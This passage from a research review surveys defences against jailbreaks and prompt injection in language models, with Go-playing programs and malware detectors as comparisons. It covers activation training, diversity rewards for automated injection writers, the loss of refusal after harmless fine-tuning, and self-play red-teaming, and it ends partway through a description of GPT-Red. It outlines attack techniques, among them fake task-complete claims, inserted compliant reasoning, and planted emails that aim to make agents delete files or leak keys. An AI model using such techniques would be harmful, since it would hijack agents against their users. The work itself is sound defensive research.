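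Training on activations did better than training on answers in eight of the ten comparisons, and one was a tie. Training on answers did better only for Phi-4-reasoning under injection, but it had badly damaged that model. The model's accuracy on one set of ordinary tasks had dropped from 70 to 7 per cent.

Two further experiments suggest why it mattered whether training acted on activations or answers. Shah and colleagues took jailbreaks that had worked on the original model, copied the reasoning that had led it to comply, and inserted this into the defended models as if it were their own. The models trained on activations still refused at least 98 per cent of the time. Most of those trained on answers lost their robustness, apparently because they had learned to follow safe reasoning with a safe answer, and the inserted reasoning was unsafe.

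The other experiment measured how the training had shifted the activations on average. Adding this shift to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made it comply. The effect was less clear in some of the other models. In Qwen3-8B, at least, the training had strengthened a fairly simple internal signal for refusal, which many different jailbreaks would have to overcome. Someone with access to the weights could therefore probably remove the protection.

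The poorer results for prompt injection are surprising because the injection attacker was a smaller model with fewer attempts. A likely reason is that training has less existing behavior to build on. The model already refuses a plain request for bomb-making instructions, so training only has to extend that refusal to disguised requests. But an instruction to begin a reply with a certain word is harmless, and the model would normally follow it. To resist the injection, the model has to detect that the instruction came from a document and not from the user.

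Alex Irpan and colleagues, who introduced the activation method in 2025, found that models that did not write out their reasoning resisted jailbreaks slightly better when trained on answers than when trained on activations. Xu and colleagues tested CircuitBreaker, another defence that trains a model's activations, on a version of Llama 3. It reduced the success of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 60 per cent. But it reduced the success of an attack that spreads the request over a long conversation by only 24 per cent, and of one that disguises the request as code by only 29 per cent.

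### More attacks, or more kinds of attack

A developer who wants broader protection could collect more attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether this helps against prompt injection. They began with two existing programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train a language model to write injections by rewarding it when one succeeds. They ran each program against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks and added every injection that worked to a training set. PISmith hijacked the model on 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33 per cent and collected 4,282.

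He and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only if it finished the user's task without obeying the injection. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attacks that neither copy had seen. One attack was fixed, and the other two were adaptive, with about 250 tries at each task. They counted only the most successful of the three against each copy. It hijacked the copy trained on 7,132 injections in 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5 per cent) and the copy trained on 4,282 injections in 11 (27.5 per cent).

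The copy trained on more attacks was therefore less robust, but the sample is small. If both copies were equally robust, and we treat the two tests as independent, a gap of eight tasks or more would appear by chance about one time in twelve. When He and colleagues used supervised training instead, the copy trained on the larger set did better by one task. They also repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, where PISmith's set again gave slightly worse results, but the two sets were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671), so this is weak evidence about the effect of quantity. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that quantity alone brings much protection, but it does not show that extra attacks do harm.

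The training method mattered at least as much. After supervised training on the same 7,132 injections, attackers hijacked Qwen3-4B on 5 tasks instead of 19, but the model also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

He and colleagues think the larger set contained many rewordings of a few techniques. The attack-writing model is rewarded when an attack succeeds, so once it finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, training does little to push it toward another. Both programs also reward variety, but that reward depends on wording, so the model can earn it by changing capital letters or adding an irrelevant sentence. A defender trained on these attacks may learn to resist many wordings of one technique and still be vulnerable to other techniques.

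To test this explanation, they needed to measure variety of technique separately from variety of wording. They had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, leaving out details such as account numbers, and turned each description into a list of numbers. They then looked for 32 components from which they could rebuild all the descriptions. Let the columns of $X$ be the descriptions, the columns of $D$ the components, and $\Gamma$ the amount of each component in each description. The program minimises

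$$\tfrac12\,\|X-D\Gamma\|^2+\alpha\,\|\Gamma\|_1.$$

The first term measures how badly the components reproduce the descriptions. The second adds up the sizes of all the amounts. Minimizing it pushes most amounts to zero, so each description uses only a few components. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strong this effect is. Each component then stands for a recurring technique, and an injection that combines two techniques appears as a mixture of two components.

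Another language model scored from 0 to 1 how fully the components found so far explained a separate collection of attacks. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.2. For PISmith, it stayed flat or fell after early training. Both programs kept adding successful injections, but these apparently contained few new techniques that the other attacks also used.

The remedy was to pay the attack-writing model for new techniques. If $s$ is 1 when an injection succeeds and 0 when it fails, and $E$ is the grader's score for how well known techniques explain it, the model earns a bonus of

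$$s\,(1-E).$$

A reworded version of a known technique has an $E$ near 1 and earns almost no bonus. An original injection that fails earns none, so the model cannot collect the bonus by writing nonsense. The program updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so each new technique soon stops earning the bonus.

With this bonus, the score on the separate attacks rose to about 0.6. The program also collected 8,299 successful injections, more than either of the others. After Qwen3-4B was trained on these injections, the most successful attack worked on 8 of the 40 tasks if the training used reinforcement learning and on only 1 if it was supervised. For Llama, the figures were 4 and 2. All four results were better than those from training on the other two sets.

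The most varied set was also the largest, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But if quantity mattered most, the copy trained on 7,132 injections should have come second under reinforcement learning, and it came last. Chen and colleagues' jailbreak results also favour variety, since 64 dissimilar attack directions protected a model about as well as all 512.

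The complete PIPETTE method also changes the defender's training. The model learns to check, before it acts, whether the material it has just read contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's task. A further reward scores individual tokens, favouring those the model would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injection than if told to obey it. This lets the training correct a particular mistake instead of marking a whole attempt as a failure.

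The stronger of the two adaptive attacks hijacked GPT-OSS-20B on 92.5 per cent of the 40 tasks before this training and 10 per cent afterwards. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate fell from 70 to 5 per cent. These percentages don't estimate the danger in ordinary use, because He and colleagues chose tasks on which fixed attacks had already hijacked an undefended model. With only 40 tasks, 5 per cent is two tasks. The practice and test tasks differed but shared some tools, such as email and banking. Nobody has checked the grader's scores against human judgement.

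### What fixed tests miss

He et al. also tested SecOPD, an earlier method that trains a model to answer as a teacher model would if the teacher saw the same material without the injection. Comparing SecOPD with PIPETTE shows how much a fixed test can miss about a model's robustness.

| Study | Model and training | Fixed attacks, before and after | Adaptive attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
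| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, injections | 92% → 18% | 100% → 95% (TAP, calendar) |
| Shah and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, activations, jailbreaks | 63% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Shah and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, activations, injections | 45–74% → 1–3% | 96% → 59% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD, injections | 18% → 0.5% | 70% → 30% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE, injections | 18% → 0.5% | 70% → 5% |

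The two trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B were equally robust to fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded six times as often against the SecOPD version as against the other. The choice of 40 difficult tasks explains part of the gap between the fixed and adaptive results, but not the difference between the two versions, which faced the same tasks.

A fixed test can favour the weaker defence. On GPT-OSS-20B, training on answers beat training on activations in all three of Shah and colleagues' fixed injection tests, but the adaptive attacker hijacked the model trained on answers more often than the one trained on activations.

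The strength of the test is therefore the best guide to whether a reported improvement will carry over. Shah and colleagues also provide good evidence that the level at which training acts matters, because they changed it while keeping the same pairs of prompts. But training need not target the activations directly, since PIPETTE works on what the model writes and still withstood most of the adaptive attacks. Using a variety of techniques plausibly helps, which agrees with the earlier jailbreak results, but the direct comparison used only 40 tasks and two small models.

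The attackers in the adaptive tests were language models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, far smaller than the best models now available, and they could not use the defended model's weights to calculate better attacks. In He and colleagues' tests, the attackers learned from the model's responses but had no instructions aimed at PIPETTE. The success rates after training are therefore best read as minimum estimates of what a determined attacker could achieve.

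## Does a model's robustness fade, and what makes it fade?

The T cells produced by smallpox vaccination decline over time, even in people who stay healthy. A model with fixed weights doesn't lose robustness just because time passes, but developers seldom leave a model unchanged for long. They train it further, their customers adapt it to new tasks, and a new version eventually replaces it, while attackers change their methods.

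### Training on a new attack

A developer who learns of a new attack will probably want to train the existing model on it, because retraining from scratch is slow. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested how such updates affect protection against earlier attacks. They trained image classifiers on a standard collection of small colour photographs and introduced four attacks in turn. The first limited the total change to the picture, the second warped the picture slightly, the third limited the change to each pixel, and the fourth shifted the colours. They trained the classifier for 100 passes through the photographs with the first attack, then for ten more passes each time they introduced a new one.

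In the simplest version, each update used only the newest attack. Training on warped pictures raised the classifier's accuracy on them from 2.1 to 54.5 per cent, but cut its accuracy under the total-change attack from 69.7 to 45.5 per cent. Two more short rounds of training then removed almost all of that gain on warped pictures. Accuracy on them fell to 11.2 per cent after the per-pixel round and 3.9 per cent after the colour round.

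This is waning, because the warping attack's limits stayed the same and only the classifier changed. But accuracy under the total-change attack went back up to 70.5 per cent after the per-pixel round, although the classifier had not trained on the total-change attack again. Both attacks alter pixels without moving them, so training on the per-pixel attack probably helped against the other. How much robustness a model loses seems to depend on how different the new attack is from the old one.

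The obvious remedy is to mix old attacks into the new training, which is called replay. In one version, the program picked one known attack for each batch of pictures, favouring attacks that the classifier handled badly. In a slower version, it tried every known attack on each picture and trained the classifier on the most damaging one.

Dai and colleagues also added a penalty for letting an attack move the classifier's scores. Let $h(x)$ be the list of scores that the classifier gives the ten classes for picture $x$, and $C(x)$ the set of altered pictures that the attacker can make from it. For $m$ pictures, the training minimises

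$$L+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\big\|h(x')-h(x_i)\big\|,$$

where $L$ is the usual loss on attacked pictures and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They proved that, apart from sampling error, the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the average distances that the two attacks can move its scores. If neither attack can move the scores far, the model can't do well against one and badly against the other.

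The table gives the classifier's accuracy after all four rounds. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack.

| Training in each round | Total change | Warping | Per-pixel change | Colour shift | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |
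| Replay, one attack per batch | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Replay, one attack per batch, with penalty | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |
| Replay, worst attack for each picture | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% |

Replay prevented most of the forgetting, and the penalty reduced it further. The penalty also gave some cross-protection. A classifier trained with it on the total-change attack alone correctly classified 48.2 per cent of warped pictures, compared with 2.1 per cent without the penalty. But the best classifier withstood all four attacks on just over a third of the pictures. On two other collections of photographs, training from scratch on all the attacks worked better than updating.

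Forgetting may be less of a problem for a model with a simpler task. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard, a separate model that screens prompts before they reach the main one. Its developers updated it on ten jailbreak methods in turn, without resetting its weights between updates, and afterwards it still blocked 98 per cent of attacks on average. A guard only has to pass or block each prompt, and the ten methods may be similar enough that learning one seldom interferes with another.

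### Training on harmless material

Training that has nothing to do with attacks can also remove protection. Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own material, such as medical questions or computer code. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an early experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful answers after researchers fine-tuned them on Alpaca and Dolly. Both datasets are general collections of instructions and answers, with nothing in them to encourage harm.

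Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured this on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, repeating each run with different random seeds, which produced 138 models. They gave each one 288 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. In 84 of them, the share of requests the model answered had risen by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, it began to lay out a plan, but after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems instead, it still refused.

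Most of these runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of the main LoRA runs that used it, Dolly in 18 of 21, and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. Mathematics and medical questions had little effect on refusal, except in OLMo-2-13B, where mathematics raised harmful answers by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed could end up 26 points apart. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of two models on the three instruction datasets, the models then answered between 41 and 84 per cent of the harmful requests.

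The loss can also be quick. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on just 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. Giving the model extra safety training first, on 10,000 examples of harmful requests and refusals, brought the rate down to zero. But training on the same 100 harmless examples then raised it to 59.6 per cent, not far below the 75.4 per cent reached without the extra safety training.

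These runs damaged the model's general performance as well as its refusals. Llama's score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell from 69 to 55 per cent after 100 examples, and to 28 per cent after 5,000, close to the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing. With LoRA, 100 examples did not raise the original model's rate of harmful answers, though 5,000 raised it to 44.8 per cent. Training on 100 harmless examples is therefore mainly a risk for developers who update every weight and train aggressively.

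In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found much less damage. They fine-tuned four small models on five datasets with LoRA, and followed each through five passes of training. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two, then less common. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest had become more harmful on average.

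They also found that, after training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single meaningless letter, which the automatic judge often marked as unsafe. Some reported losses of safety may therefore be losses of coherence. This is unlikely to explain Cao and colleagues' results, because their judges had a separate label for incoherent answers, and two judges from different developers agreed on 98.7 per cent of the LoRA models' answers. The difference in results more likely comes from the choice of models, the length of training and the definition of a harmful answer. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusal, but a developer has to test the fine-tuned model to find out by how much.

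### What the model forgets

A model might start answering harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it still does and answers anyway. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple formulas that use a model's activations to score how harmful a request is. They fitted the probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. If fine-tuning had erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, the old probes would no longer separate them.

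They measured this separation as

$$d'=\frac{\text{average score of harmful requests}-\text{average score of harmless requests}}{\text{typical spread of the scores}},$$

and compared its value before and after fine-tuning. At the last token of the user's request, every fine-tuned model kept at least 97 per cent of the original separation, including one that went on to answer 92 per cent of the harmful requests. The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last token before the model begins its reply. There, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38 per cent, compared with 87 per cent in the others. The more a model's refusal had weakened, the less separation remained.

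The individual requests follow the same pattern. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one, the requests a model went on to answer had a median position of 0.39 just before the reply, while those it refused had a median of 0.62. At the end of the request itself, the two groups had similar positions. The models still detected that a request was harmful, but this had less effect on how they began their answers.

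The probes did less well on requests from other sources. In models with weakened refusal, they kept a median of 84 per cent of the separation at the end of the request and 46 per cent just before the reply, so these models may have lost some of the distinction. A probe can also show only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They measured how sensitive a refusal is to small changes in the weights. For each harmful request, they calculated the gradient $g$, which gives the direction and rate at which changing the weights would alter the probability of a refusal. They then averaged over the requests to form the matrix

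$$F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,g_i^{\top}.$$

The largest eigenvalue of $F$ measures sensitivity in the direction where refusals are most easily disturbed. After training on 100 harmless examples, this eigenvalue was 11.2 times as large as before in one part of the model's last layer, compared with only 1.2 times for answers to science questions. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning disrupts the last step from recognising harm to refusing, but leaves the recognition largely intact.

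Their most striking experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. They copied the safe model's last-layer activations into the fine-tuned model at the start of its reply, which restored 97 per cent of the original preference for refusing. But the model chooses its first word directly from those activations, so copying them would restore the refusal almost regardless of what had gone wrong in earlier layers.

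After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. This resembles revaccination. The quick recovery is consistent with the model still recognising harm, but doesn't prove it, because a model could also reach zero by refusing almost anything that resembled the ten examples.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this kind of loss as forgetting and tries to prevent it with methods from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new things without losing old ones. The model does forget a learned habit, but the probes suggest that it mostly keeps the knowledge behind that habit.

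Researchers disagree about why harmless data do this. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) attributes much of the damage to a small part of the training data, including records of failed tool use, arithmetic told as a story, and direct answers to coding tasks. If so, a developer could prevent much of the damage by removing those examples. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful training data. Harmful answers still rose to 52.7 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for 100 random examples, so choosing the data carefully prevented less than half of the damage.

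*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) attributes fading robustness to the training process itself. Even if the first steps avoid the directions in which refusal is sensitive, the curvature of the loss gradually bends the path of training towards them, and the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. If harmful answers followed that law throughout a run, the first eighth of training would do about one four-thousandth of the damage. In Cao and colleagues' runs, it did about two fifths (9 of the final 22 points). This does not refute the law, which describes a loss rather than a rate of harmful answers and may apply only to the very beginning of training, but it does make the law a poor guide to how long a developer can safely train.

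This is waning in the sense that the model changed while the requests stayed the same. The amount and kind of training caused it, and time mattered only because it gave people more opportunities to train. The tests used plain harmful requests, so they show that models become less likely to refuse those requests. That models also lose robustness to jailbreaks is an inference, though a fairly safe one where a model now answers the plain request, since nobody needs a jailbreak for that. Training on activations gave the best protection against adaptive jailbreaks, but that protection may be especially easy to lose, because the training works on the few tokens between the request and the reply, and Cao and colleagues found the damage at the last of these tokens.

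### Replacing the model

When a developer releases a new version of a model, the old version is as robust as before, but most people no longer use it. The new version has to acquire robustness through its own training. It may start from different weights and learn from different data, and its developer may have tried to make it refuse less often.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety, and another language model wrote the attacks. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed that the answer was harmful.

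Two kinds of attack ran in full against all three models, for a total of 15,652 attempts on each model. In one, the attacker adjusted its prompts after seeing the model's replies. In the other, it reworded the request once and got no feedback. The table also shows success rates among only the attempts that received a reply, since the models differed greatly in how often they returned nothing.

| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
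|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of attack | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive attack | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive attack, where the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Single rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Single rewording, where the model replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell below Opus 4.8's level in Fable 5.1. Much of Fable 5's advantage against the adaptive attack came from not replying. It replied to only 56 per cent of attempts, compared with 91 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 76 per cent for Fable 5.1. When it did reply, the attack worked almost as often as it did on Opus 4.8. Missing replies don't explain the results for single rewordings, where Fable 5.1 did far worse than Fable 5 even among attempts that got a reply.

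Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5 and used a newer model to write the attacks, so part of the increase in successful attacks may come from a better attacker. A better attacker would not explain why Fable 5.1 did better in some areas, such as child safety, where the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle whether the attacker contributed to the increase, but Franco has not done this. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on how many judges must agree. Opus 4.8 is slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if two are enough, but Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule.

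Over more versions, models have usually become more robust. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 jailbreak methods against four Llama and eight GPT models and found that newer models generally resisted them better, especially within the same family. Developers could have trained the later models on methods that were already public, so this partly measures protection against old attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as techniques that succeed more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none in the most recent Claude and GPT models, or in Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. This is compatible with Franco's results, because a test with a 75 per cent threshold would not detect a change from 3 to 8 per cent.

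A new version of a model can be less robust than the old one even though neither version has lost any robustness, and even if attackers haven't changed. This differs from both waning and escape, but someone whose assistant switches to the new version overnight is still less protected than the day before, and can't tell the difference from outside.

### Fixed defences against changing attacks

To isolate escape, a researcher has to keep the defence fixed and test it on attacks in the order they appeared. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) did this in *JailbreaksOverTime* for a jailbreak detector, a small model that flags suspicious prompts. They gathered about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023, trained the detector on the first month's data, and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent over the next nine months.

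The detector's weights had not changed, so its decline can't be waning. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and so weren't trying to get past it. Jailbreaks changed because people were trying to get past the chat models, and those changes also made the detector less effective. Attackers who could test their prompts against the detector would probably have defeated it much sooner.

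The timeline is also partly a reconstruction. Most of the jailbreaks were samples from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues sampled the templates according to their popularity each day, and treated the day a template was most popular as its first appearance. Some of the "new" jailbreaks of August may therefore have existed in February, when few people used them. If so, the detector would have lacked cross-protection against them from the beginning, and missed attacks would have risen when these jailbreaks became popular.

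In a separate test, Piet and colleagues tried the detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from their collection. Even with weekly updates on the collected jailbreaks, it caught only 10 per cent of one kind and 14 per cent of the other, among those that had produced harmful answers. By comparison, gradual change in popular jailbreaks lowered the detector's performance by a few percentage points over most of a year.

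Security researchers have been measuring this kind of change for longer in malware (harmful software). *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports on a detector trained on three months of samples and tested on each of the following months in a 14-month collection. Malware from families not in its training data grew from 1.3 to 18 per cent of the monthly total. The detector caught 97 to 99 per cent of malware from familiar families but 70 to 96 per cent from new ones, and the new families accounted for nearly all the loss in detection. A detector retrained every month caught 99.5 per cent of all malware in the last two months, compared with 96.2 per cent for the one that was not retrained.

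These are the only losses here that researchers have tracked month by month, and both studies concern detectors. Chat models' own refusals very likely become less effective against new attacks in the same way, since trained models do much worse against adaptive attackers than against fixed ones. But this is an inference from tests made at a single point in time.

Retraining a detector on recent material restores its accuracy, but forgetting can then reduce its robustness. *REPLICANT* (2026) followed malware detectors, some of them adversarially trained, over three years. An attacker with access to an adversarially trained detector's internals, using a method fixed at the start, succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time on average. Updating the detector with newer samples made it better at recognising new malware, but the same attacker's success rate rose to 19.4 per cent, so the detector's robustness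 had waned against an attack that had not changed. With a modified form of retraining, the attacker's success rate stayed at 0.6 per cent and the detector recognised new malware just as well.

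## Does repeated exposure to new attacks keep a model robust?

Replaying old attacks can stop a model from forgetting them, but it doesn't prepare the model for attacks that nobody has found yet. A developer can try to find those first by running an attacker against the model, training the model on the attacks it finds, and repeating the process on the improved model. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) ran nine rounds of this on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

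### Nine rounds of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. It learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits per move.

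Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around some of the attacker's own. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, and the attacker captures all of it. The attacker could still win when KataGo's search was increased to ten million visits per move. One of the researchers learned to carry out this cyclic attack by hand.

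Tseng and colleagues trained their attackers the same way. The attacker plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. It can run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it has no access to the weights.

Robustness seemed unusually easy to achieve in Go. The program is much stronger than any human, the attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well doesn't conflict with withstanding attacks. There was also a clear target, because a person can quite quickly teach a novice to avoid the cyclic attack.

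In each round, the researchers first trained KataGo on games, 18 per cent of them against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would still play ordinary Go well. Once its results stopped improving, they froze it and trained the attacker against it until the attacker won most games or used up its budget. KataGo's training data kept games from all the earlier rounds, a form of replay.

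The final version of KataGo beat every attacker from the first eight rounds, and with enough search it lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained on. The researchers then trained the attacker against this final version, and the attacker won 42 per cent of games even when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits. The attacker still used a cyclic attack, but with a smaller group of stones inside the ring. To a human player, the variations look much the same and are about equally easy to handle. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general.

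The ninth-round attacker had inherited what its eight predecessors had learned, an advantage that an outside attacker would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another attacker separately, starting from an early version of the original attacker that did not yet use the cyclic attack and giving it no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. It still found a cyclic attack, and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The nine rounds had clearly helped, since the original attacker had quickly learned to beat an undefended KataGo at high visit counts too.

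### Other defences, and what the attacks cost

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already tried a simpler defence. From December 2022, he had a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, begin from handmade positions that contained a ring. A year later, the program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned that attacker against the improved program, using 8 per cent as much computing as the defence had used. The attacker's win rate rose from zero to as much as 92 per cent.

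They also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, another cyclic attacker was winning more than half of its games against the new version.

To test whether the weakness came from the design of KataGo's network, the researchers trained a new program from scratch using a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. A retrained version of the original attacker beat that program too.

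| Program under attack | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
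| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Training the ninth-round attacker took 26 per cent as much computing as training the program it faced, and training the separate attacker took less than 5 per cent. The program's total includes all the computing that first made KataGo good at Go. During the nine rounds, the attack side used 18 times as much computing as the defence side. Dividing 26 by 18 suggests that the nine rounds of defence took at most about 1.4 per cent of the final program's total, so even the separate attacker may well have used more computing than all the defensive training.

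Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any fixed attack took few resources. But each defence gave little protection against other attacks, and finding the next attack took more resources. They suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might be enough to protect a Go program fully, if researchers could find a faster way to generate it.

A low attack success rate can make a model look robust when the attacker has merely stopped learning. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained on, but the ninth-round attacker beat all of those versions, even at high visits. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck on strategies that no small change could improve.

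### A guarantee at equilibrium

A developer can train an attacker and a defender together, so that each keeps adjusting to the other, instead of alternating long phases of attack and defence. Researchers call this self-play. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender.

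As attacker, the model rewrites a request. The request may be harmful, such as asking for a program that deletes government files, or similar but harmless, such as asking for a program that reads public government files. The model tries to make the harmful request look innocent and the harmless one look suspicious. It then answers the rewritten request as defender, without seeing the reasoning behind the attack. A judge model scores the exchange. The defender is rewarded for giving safe answers, refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones, and the attacker loses as much as the defender gains from these rewards.

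Liu and colleagues prove that a simpler version of this game has a safe equilibrium. Let $r(p,a)$ be the judge's score for answer $a$ to prompt $p$, between −1 and 1. A negative score means the answer is harmful, and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

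Let $V$ be the average score at equilibrium and $D^*$ the defender's strategy. The defender could always refuse, which would score 0, so $V$ can't be below 0. The attacker could send the same prompt $p$ every time. If some prompt gave a score below $V$, the attacker would switch to it, and the game would not have been at equilibrium. So for every prompt $p$,

$$r\big(p,\,D^*(p)\big)\;\ge\;V\;\ge\;0.$$

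No prompt can then get a harmful answer from the model. This guarantee is much stronger than any that testing can provide, because it covers prompts that nobody has tried.

However, the promise holds only at equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult to reach. Training improves each side a little against its current opponent, and the two can end up cycling through the same strategies. Suppose a small model can learn to resist role-play or ciphers but not both at once. The attacker uses role-play until the defender resists it, then switches to ciphers. The defender learns to resist ciphers but loses its resistance to role-play, so the attacker switches back. Each side improves against its current opponent at every step, but neither makes lasting progress. Training can also stall, as it did for some of the Go attackers, when a better attack exists but no small change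 leads to it.

The Go program KataGo shows that training through self-play can leave a model exploitable. Go is a zero-sum game, so no opponent could exploit KataGo if it had reached equilibrium. Yet a program that amateurs can beat won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo.

The theorem has other limits even at equilibrium. An answer counts as safe if the judge scores it as safe, so the guarantee doesn't cover harmful answers that the judge scores wrongly. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the inequality applies to the average score, and a prompt that usually gets a good answer but occasionally gets a dangerous one could still satisfy it. In the game that Liu and colleagues actually trained on, the attacker could only rewrite requests from a list, so there were many possible prompts it couldn't produce.

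In their experiments, the attacks were about a fifth more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The model also did better on public jailbreak tests than one trained on fixed attacks, although those tests were fixed collections too. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a different algorithm to train attackers and defenders in alternation. Its defenders were about as safe as those from comparable methods, but its attacks tended to become less varied as training went on.

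### GPT-Red

OpenAI has run self-play on a far larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker model that started with the weights of GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. It learned mostly to write prompt injections, with some training on jailbreaks. The training repeats seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, such as fixing some code or answering a question from the user's email, and one of several defender models.
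2. It picks a place where a real attacker could plant text, such as one web page or one email, and a goal, such as deleting the user's files or posting a secret key to a website.
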